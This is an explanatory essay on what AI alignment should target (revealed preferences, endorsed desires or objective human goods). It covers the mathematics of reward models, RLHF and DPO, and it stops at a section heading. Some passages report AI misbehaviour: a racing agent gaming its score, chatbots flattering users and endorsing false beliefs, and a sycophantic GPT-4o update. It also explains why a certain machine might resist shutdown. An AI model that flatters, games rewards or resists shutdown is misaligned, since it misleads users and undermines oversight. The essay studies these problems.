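# Human Goods, Endorsed Desires and Revealed Preferences as Targets for AI Alignment

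## What an AI system could be aligned to

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. An *alignment target* is whatever a system has to track or serve to count as aligned, such as a user's instructions, preferences or welfare. Most developers today work with preferences. They collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, then train the system to give more answers like the ones people picked. This practice rests on *preferentism*, the view that preferences represent human values adequately and that AI should satisfy them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) finds this assumption, stated or unstated, in most systems that companies deploy at scale.

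Philosophers have proposed other measures of what is good for a person. Natural law ethics, whose classic author is the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, starts from human goods such as life, knowledge and friendship, which are worth having whether or not someone chooses them. Another approach, begun by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, starts from the desires people want to have. Either measure could in principle replace preferences as the target, though the two would sometimes conflict.

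### A technical question and an ethical one

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we "really desire". Others have since described the goal in terms of "human values" or the user's intentions. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes these goals in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). A person can desire something she does not value, or intend something only because she has the facts wrong.

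Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part (how to encode values or principles so that a system reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values or principles to encode). He doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers could finish the technical part first and load in whatever values we like afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This fits moral theories based on maximising something, especially utilitarianism. It is much less clear how to train such a system to respect rights, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good would result. So the choice of training method may already favour some values over others.

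If an AI system learned its values from people, somebody would still have to decide whose conduct it learns from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. A record of what people do, however large, does not settle what anyone ought to do, because the people in it could be mistaken.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann (2026) separates the problem of choosing a target from the problems of finding out what people want and keeping up as their wants change, partly under the influence of AI. He takes all three as evidence that alignment is underspecified. The distinction is useful even if one doesn't accept that conclusion, because a system that could read minds would still need to be told which of the things in a person's mind to serve.

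OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The core of that document is an order of authority among instructions, with OpenAI's hard rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the model should write it without opening with the ethics of tobacco. OpenAI adds that intelligence alone does not determine how a model should trade one value against another. The target therefore appears to consist of instructions with some limits around them, but it also requires some idea of what benefits a user, because OpenAI undertakes to optimise responses for the user's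 benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

The research literature is often less explicit about the target. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that authors rarely address the difference between values and preferences, and that the popular phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless" leaves the goal underspecified. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who use the word "alignment" also disagree about what they are aligning. On one conception, a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users set, which makes "aligned" close in meaning to "functional".

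### Gabriel's six candidates

Gabriel's list is the usual starting point for sorting this out. He considers one person and one system, and asks what the system should do:

1. **Instructions:** what the person tells it to do.
2. **Expressed intentions:** what she means it to do.
3. **Revealed preferences:** what her behaviour shows that she prefers.
4. **Ideal (or informed) preferences:** what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed.
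5. **Interests:** what is best for her, objectively speaking.
6. **Values:** what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that.

For the most part, each target on the list fixes a problem with the one before it. Instructions go wrong when they are taken literally, as King Midas's wish for the golden touch did. An artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, but people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast system will meet situations about which its user has formed no intention.

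Revealed preferences can guide a system, which can watch what people do and infer what they want. This inference is uncertain because many different reward functions (rules that assign a number to each outcome) make the same behaviour optimal, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000. A function that assigns zero to everything makes any behaviour optimal. Inferring a preference from choices requires assumptions about how rational the chooser is. Gabriel also sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what a system does, since many of them come from ignorance, addiction or being long used to having little.

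Ideal preferences are preferences corrected for ignorance and poor reasoning. Making those corrections requires going beyond the data, and a well-informed, perfectly logical person may still want to harm herself or somebody else. Aligning AI to a person's interests avoids the problem of self-harm. Gabriel thinks people disagree about interests less than one might expect, because most accept that health, security, education, autonomy and relationships belong to a good life. But an act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as stealing sometimes is. Values also account for the claims of other people, and Gabriel settles on them as the target, in the form of principles that people with differing moral beliefs could accept as fair.

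Revealed preferences are third on this list, and the goods of natural law are a version of the fifth. Endorsed desires, the ones a person approves of on reflection, have no entry of their own. The fourth entry comes nearest, but a person can have an informed desire that she doesn't endorse. A smoker may know every medical fact about cigarettes, want one anyway, and wish that she didn't.

### Three families of theory about a good life

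Whether serving any of these targets benefits a person depends on what well-being is, meaning what is ultimately good *for* someone and not just useful for getting something else. Philosophers mostly sort theories of well-being as Derek Parfit did in 1984, into theories of pleasure, satisfied desire, and objective goods. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's wording to argue for a broader classification, but his division is good enough for classifying the three targets.

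Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you wanted, such as that of writing a great novel, without your actually doing it. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience matters to them. A hedonist can reply that this intuition deserves less trust than it gets.

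Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. This explains why someone who wants to write a novel would refuse to enter the experience machine, where she would not actually write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry traces the current dominance of desire theories to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices and represent as "utility functions". Preference-based AI training draws on the same idea.

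Simple desire theories of well-being face counterexamples. Parfit imagined a drug, free and in endless supply, that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning. If well-being is just the sum of satisfied desires, the addict's life goes very well. A *global* desire theory avoids this conclusion by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Another difficult case is an orphan who has known only a monastery and chooses to stay, with no conception of life outside it. To deal with this case, theorists ask what people would desire if they were fully informed. John Rawls gave an example that is difficult for that version, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would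 then be the best life for her.

Others think that we want to write a good novel because it seems worth doing, and that our wanting it doesn't make it worthwhile. This thought leads to objective list theories, which hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people independently of pleasure or desire. Proponents have to explain what is on the list and why. Perfectionists say these things are good for people because they perfect human nature. ("Perfectionism" can also mean the view that some ways of living are objectively better, and that this may guide how we treat others or govern.) The obvious objection to objective lists is that they are elitist, since they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One reply is to count a good only when the person enjoys or wants it. Another is to put autonomy on the list.

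Revealed preferences and endorsed desires both fall under desire theories of well-being. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, explicitly places desires about desires there. Basic goods fall under objective list theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the list of John Finnis, a leading modern natural law theorist, among them. The boundary can blur when a system serves desires that a person *would* have under better conditions but does not have now, because it then satisfies none of her actual desires. The encyclopedia treats such a theory as an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires to identify what belongs on the list. A designer who starts with endorsed desires and idealises them far enough may therefore end up with an objective list.

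### The student and her essays

Suppose a student asks an AI assistant every night to write her essays. The assistant sometimes shows her two replies side by side, a finished essay and coaching to help her write her own, and she picks the essay 8 times in 10. She also says she wants to become someone who enjoys writing. Her teacher has a stake in this too, but this example considers only what would serve the student.

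If the assistant goes by her choices, it should write the essay, which is also what she asked for. But her eight picks don't reveal her reasons. She may dislike writing, have a deadline at midnight, or have found the coaching poor, and any of these would lead to the same picks.

Her wish to enjoy writing is a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. A finished essay every night does not help her fulfil it, because it gives her no practice at writing. Writing short pieces on subjects she already cares about, with light correction, might help more. But people often say one thing and do another. Li cites research on this gap going back to 1934, and work showing that circumstances can push people into acts that do not match their values. So we cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether her remark or her clicking is the better guide to what she wants.

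A third answer comes from the good of knowledge, which depends on what she comes to understand, whether or not she enjoys it. She could learn to love writing stories and still not know the history her course covers. An hour of hard questions about the set text might teach her a lot, even if it put her off writing for a week. A finished essay would also have some value by this measure if she read it closely.

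*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and notes that it is unclear which layer should have authority. This describes the conflict between her nightly choices and her hope for herself, but it doesn't account for knowledge, which on the natural law view is good for her at every layer, even those where she shows no interest in it.

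### When help becomes paternalism

An assistant that coaches her when she asked for an essay is open to the charge of paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another when:

- the act (or omission) interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented;
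- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

A person who has not consented may not have refused either, since they may not know that anything is happening. Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define. Force and lies clearly qualify. But a father who distrusts his daughter's judgment about money might leave her share to a sibling to spend in her interest. It is hard to say what he interfered with, since she had no legal claim to the money.

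If the assistant secretly wrote worse essays to push her into doing her own, it would deceive her, and all three conditions would hold. If it openly declined and offered coaching, it would look more like the father. If it offered coaching first but would still write the essay on request, it would be giving her a *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that removes none of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, call nudging for a person's own good paternalism, but much of it doesn't meet Dworkin's conditions. Dworkin advises choosing the definition that best fits the problems at hand. An assistant seldom has the power to forbid anything but constantly has chances to steer people, so for AI it is more useful to define paternalism broadly, as interfering with or steering a person without her consent on the ground that it is for her own good.

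People who accept some paternalism differ over how much. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that restricting an action can be justified only when the person did not choose it in a substantially voluntary way. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he does. A hard paternalist thinks stopping him is at least sometimes permissible even if he knows. In the student's case, a soft paternalist might have the assistant check once that she understands what she loses by having it write the nightly essays, and then write the essay. A hard paternalist could have it keep withholding the essay even if she understands.

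Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes with someone's *means* because they are likely to defeat her own ends, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the ends themselves because they are mistaken. The choice of alignment target affects which kind an assistant engages in when it holds back the student's essay. This is weak paternalism if her end is to enjoy writing, because the assistant interferes only with a poor means to that end, but strong if her end is to have the essay done by midnight.

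None of the three theories of well-being settles what the assistant may do. Someone can firmly believe that knowledge is good for the student and that nobody may impose it on her. Laukkonen and colleagues accept guidance towards a person's higher-order goals when she has authorised it, but object when others define or enforce those goals for her. The student has said she wants to enjoy writing, but she has never authorised the assistant to hold back her essays for that reason, and she has turned down the coaching 8 times in 10.

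## How people's choices become a reward signal

To train an assistant on the student's picks, an engineer has to turn them into numbers. The engineer usually infers preferences from the picks, represents those preferences as a utility function, and then trains a *reward model*, which learns from comparisons to score each output. The engineer then trains the assistant to produce outputs that score higher. Every step adds an assumption about the student.

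### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the theory of revealed preference in 1938 to explain what consumers buy without appealing to their satisfaction. If a shopper buys A when she could have afforded B, she reveals a preference for A over B. Samuelson's *weak axiom* requires that she then never buy B when she could afford A. The *strong axiom*, which Hendrik Houthakker added later, rules out longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A. A shopper who satisfies the strong axiom behaves as though she had a single ranking of everything on sale and always bought the highest-ranked item she could afford.

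Someone with cyclical preferences can be exploited by a *money pump*. She will pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, which leaves her with B again and less money. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes research that used such trades to extract value from language models.

The theory assumes that choices express preferences and that they all reflect one stable ranking. Taken at face value, the student's choices violate the weak axiom, since she took the essay eight times and the coaching twice when both were on offer. An economist could answer that her circumstances differed from night to night, so she never faced the same choice twice, but any behaviour can be made consistent if the options can be redescribed freely enough. AI developers usually treat some of her choices as noise instead. Gabriel adds that revealed preferences are a reliable guide only to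 the kinds of choices people actually face.

People are bad at describing what they want, which is one reason to rely on their choices anyway. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The experimenters gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's choices and another copy the instructions, then had both predict 13 new choices by the same person. The copy given the choices predicted 74% correctly, and the copy given the instructions predicted 71%. Just two past choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did. When an AI faced the same problems and wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choice data, so the problem seems to be how people write instructions rather than language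 itself.

The advantage is small, and the written instructions worked better for about a quarter of the people. The experiment scores both agents by how well they predict what people choose next, so if someone wrote down how she *wishes* she chose, her instructions would count as bad.

### From a ranking to a utility function

A ranking gives the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure strength by looking at choices between lotteries. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms are:

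- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others doesn't change which of them she prefers.

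Suppose the student ranks the finished essay above coaching and coaching above no help. If she is indifferent between getting coaching for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of the essay and a 30% chance of no help, we can assign the essay a utility of 1, no help 0 and coaching 0.7. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so comparing her utilities with someone else's requires a further assumption.

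People violate independence in predictable ways. Someone choosing between a sure prize and a chance at a larger one may take the sure prize, but switch to the larger one when both probabilities are cut by the same factor. Under expected utility theory, the cut should make no difference. Ellis and Huang included such problems, and people who switched more often were harder to predict, especially from their written instructions. Completeness is also doubtful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people have *preferential gaps*, pairs of options where they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good.

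The theorem derives utilities from preferences. It doesn't show that people choose by consulting a utility function in their heads. Reward modelling, however, treats a hidden score as the source of people's choices and tries to recover it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Neither theory so far has room for the student's two coaching picks, so developers need a model of inconsistent choice. Most use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most common basis for training reward models. It gives the probability that someone picks A over B as

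P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the reward of A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap between the rewards grows. For the student, σ(gap) = 0.8, so the reward gap between the essay and the coaching is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Engineers don't solve this equation pair by pair. They train a neural network on many comparisons so that it can also score replies nobody has compared. For each comparison, the network incurs a loss of

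−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small if it scored the chosen reply well above the rejected one and large if it did the opposite. On the student's ten comparisons, the average loss is 0.69 with a gap of zero, 0.50 with a gap of 1.39 and 0.65 with a gap of 3. The last figure is higher because of the two nights she chose coaching. If she had picked the essay every time, widening the gap would always reduce the loss, and no finite gap would be best.

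Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward does not change the predicted choices. A reward model therefore cannot distinguish a choice between two excellent replies from a choice between two useless ones. The gap also measures how reliably she picks the essay, not how much she prefers it. The formula assumes that people choose more reliably when they care more, but she could pick the essay 80% of the time and hardly care which she got.

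*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model, which it says real data often violate: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in rewards matters, and comparisons are independent and unaffected by who is judging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the task and disagreement about values.

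In other words, the model requires odds to multiply. If the student picks the essay over coaching at odds of 4 to 1, and coaching over a bare outline at 2 to 1, she has to pick the essay over the outline at 8 to 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly when rewards can represent a set of comparisons. When they can't, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. Suppose the student picks the essay over coaching, coaching over the outline, and the outline over the essay, each two times in three. If each pair comes up equally often, the closest fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

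### Training the assistant on the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant next trains to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Its objective is

average reward − β × drift from the starting model,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the assistant close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the assistant from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

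This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the essay and the coaching start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the essay becomes e^(1.39/0.1) = 4^10, or 1,048,576, times as likely as the coaching. The assistant would then offer coaching about once in a million nights, although the student chose it on two nights in ten.

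| How often she picks the essay | Reward gap | Optimal odds, β = 1 | Optimal odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |

With β = 1 the assistant reproduces her choice rate. Any smaller value exaggerates it, and her choices don't determine which value is right. Real training may not reach these optima, and real starting models seldom give two replies equal probability. But even if the starting model coached a thousand times for every time it wrote the essay, the optimum would still favour the essay by about a thousand to one.

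*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. They turned the solution around, so that the reward of a reply equals β times the log of how much more likely the trained assistant is to give it than the starting model was, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. When you subtract one reward from another, that term cancels. The Bradley–Terry formula then contains only the probabilities of the two models, and engineers can train the assistant directly on the comparisons with the loss

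−log σ(β log[new(chosen) / old(chosen)] − β log[new(rejected) / old(rejected)]),

where "new" and "old" are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give a reply.

Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default. For the student's ten comparisons, the optimum under DPO is the same million to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two approximations in standard RLHF. It converts comparisons into individual scores, and it relies on the reward model to score replies unlike those it was trained on. DPO removes only the second, so if the Bradley–Terry assumption misrepresents the student, DPO misrepresents her in the same way.

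### What an even split could mean

Suppose people picked the essay in exactly half of the recorded choices. The reward gap is then zero, but at least three different situations would produce that result.

The records may come from one student who doesn't mind which reply she gets. Or she may find the two replies incomparable, because one saves her an evening's work, the other teaches her something, and she has no common scale for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more serious example, a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone forced to choose might pick either. Finally, the records may pool many students, half of whom always want the essay and half of whom never do.

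Since the model receives the same 50% in each case, it learns the same rewards, and training on them doesn't change the relative likelihood of the two replies. This does the indifferent student no harm. If the two replies were equally likely initially, everyone in the divided group gets the wrong one half the time. The student who finds them incomparable might have preferred to decide each night for herself.

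Developers would need other evidence to tell these cases apart. Slightly improving one essay should lead someone who was indifferent to choose it, but it may not sway someone who finds the options incomparable. Recording who made each choice would show whether the group is divided. Raheja and Pochhi report that without such records, developers cannot identify the types of annotators from pairwise comparisons and need people to rank three or more replies.

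### What pooled comparisons add up to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing or what instructions they had. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is, in effect, the average probability that people prefer it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.

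In a hypothetical group of five students, three rank the finished essay first, an outline second and coaching third. The other two rank the outline first, coaching second and the essay third. The essay beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The outline wins 40% of its comparisons with the essay but 100% of those with coaching, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the outline highest, and the assistant learns to write outlines.

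Some people would welcome this, since the outline is nobody's last choice. But if the developers drop coaching from the comparisons, the essay wins, even though no student has changed her mind. The three who want the essay could also get it by pretending to like the outline least, which would lower the outline's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in general have this kind of incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers meant to choose one.

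Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If 80% of the choices go against the grant, the reward gap is ln 4, the same as for our one student with her ten choices. The high-income students save a little reading, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college. Averaging utilities could favour mentioning the grant if the minority gained enough from it, but the comparisons don't directly measure how much anyone gains.

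As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply. On a dataset that combined judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, the ranges reflected the uncertainty where the two aims conflicted. This can warn developers of a disagreement, but they still have to decide what to do about it.

### Separating values from mistakes

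Even unlimited data on one person's choices wouldn't be enough to tell what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents her values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. The student may want essays and choose sensibly, she may want to avoid essays but always do the opposite of what she values, or she may value nothing and act out of fixed habit. All three combinations predict every choice she makes, so watching her for longer won't show which is correct.

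Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account also has to describe human biases. For any plausible account, there is also one of similar complexity with the opposite values and an opposite planner. These arguments are partly informal, because they depend on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language and nobody has settled what that means. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions (assumptions about what counts as a mistake) that don't come from the behaviour.

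The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes are random noise, so whatever someone picks more often must be what she values more. It can explain the student's two coaching picks as mistakes, but not her eight essay picks. If she wants to write her own essays but gives in most nights because she is tired, the model ranks the two options in the wrong order.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An observer would then give more weight to choices made after long thought. This assumption is more realistic than one of random noise, but it still has to come from outside the data.

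### Preferentism and its defenders

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break the preferentist approach into four theses:

1. People's behaviour is roughly an attempt to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency means maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as much as possible.
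4. An AI system aligned with several people does the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and find that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four theses. Someone can accept one thesis and reject another. An economist could use the first to predict what the student will click on tonight but deny the third, that an assistant should give her whatever she clicks on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four and would align AI with norms suited to its role. They object, among other things, that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it or a considered judgment in its favour. The student may be disposed to choose the essay but judge, on reflection, that coaching is better.

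Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They started from four much-cited papers on training AI with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Of these 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, and 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

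Papers that cite work on human feedback are likely to use preferences, so the choice of sample partly determines the result. The sample also stops at 2024. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement between readers overall, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles and 84% on whether it uses utility maximisation. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values. Corrected for chance, that is only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although this statistic also tends to be low when most papers get the same answer. Readers agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The figures for preferences and utility are therefore the most trustworthy, at least for this part of the literature.

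Some people defend preferences as the target deliberately, most famously the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If it is uncertain, it can take a person's reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something people don't want, and let them switch it off. Russell uses "preference" broadly, for how someone ranks entire futures, including what happens to other people. Another attraction of this approach is that engineers don't have to decide what a good life is.

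Several objections to reward models don't apply to Russell's proposal. For example, an assistant that favours the essay by a million to one after ten comparisons is acting with the kind of certainty he warns against. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a more serious problem for him, because a machine that learns about preferences from behaviour has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and observing more behaviour won't correct a bad assumption. Even the off-switch argument requires the machine to assume that people who reach for the switch usually have a good reason. Russell acknowledges that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, and that people's preferences change and can be antisocial.

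### Revealed preference applied to AI agents

Economists have begun to apply the same theory to AI systems that choose on someone's behalf. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) models an agent that chooses as its user would with probability α and otherwise follows its own utility function. He calls α the agent's *compliance*, and the similarity between the two utility functions its *alignment*. A fully compliant agent makes the same choices as a perfectly aligned one, even if its own utility function is badly misaligned. But a small drop in compliance could then do its user a lot of harm, whereas it would change nothing if the agent were perfectly aligned.

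Suleymanov detects a mixture of two sets of preferences using a property of the Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. If a chooser has a single utility function, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. In his worked example, the user values four options at 1, 2, 4 and 5, while the agent values them at 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent chooses according to the user's values with probability α, set at three quarters, and otherwise according to its own. Its odds of picking the first option over the second are 7 to 11 when only those two are available and 4 to 5 when all four are, which reveals the second set of preferences.

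If an analyst can observe both the user's and the agent's choices, she can generally recover α and both utility functions. If she sees only the agent's choices and there are at least four options, she can still recover the two functions in most cases, but she can't tell which is the user's. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) distinguishes bad decisions caused by a model's false beliefs from those caused by misaligned preferences.

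Suleymanov's framework takes the user's choices as the standard, including how often she makes each one. An assistant perfectly aligned with the student would therefore write her essay on eight nights out of ten and coach her on the other two. The assistant trained on the same ten choices with β = 0.1 would almost never coach her. Which assistant serves her better depends on whether she picked coaching by mistake or because she wanted to learn.

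## Where satisfied preferences and a person's good come apart

Even if the assistant knew the student's preferences exactly, satisfying them could leave her worse off. She might be mistaken about the facts, acting out of a habit she can't break, or choosing for somebody else's sake. She might have lowered her hopes to suit her circumstances, or the assistant might even have caused her to have the preference.

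### False beliefs and flattery

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants to mix a liquid with tonic and drink it because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Anyone who hands him the glass satisfies the preference he is acting on and poisons him. A preferentist can answer that he really wanted gin, which seems right in this case. It is harder to say what someone really wanted when the system that satisfies her preference also gave her the false belief behind it, and she is pleased with the result.

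AI assistants can satisfy users' preferences without doing them good when they show *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models available in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot approved of what the person had done in one version and disapproved in the other. People with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points further in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

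The experiment had no neutral chatbot, and the disapproving one had to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). So part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's self-ratings, and it isn't very surprising that people liked the approving one better. We also don't know who was right in these disputes, but two companion experiments help with that. In these, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had already judged them to be in the wrong, and reading an approving reply raised their self-ratings by even more, between 1.5 and 2 points.

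Anthropic has looked for similar effects among its own users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They count a person as *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. This is seldom visible in a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for it. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that the government was stalking her. Severe cases were rare, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment.

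Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs that harm had happened, ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regrets such as "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, which suggests that they reflected harm only when users noticed it.

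This comparison can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The classification is also rough. Claude's labels fell within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have a robust wish to defer.

They also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. So the reward model didn't favor such replies the way users seemed to, but it did little to reduce them.

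In April 2025, a failure of this kind occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

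### Habits people would rather not have

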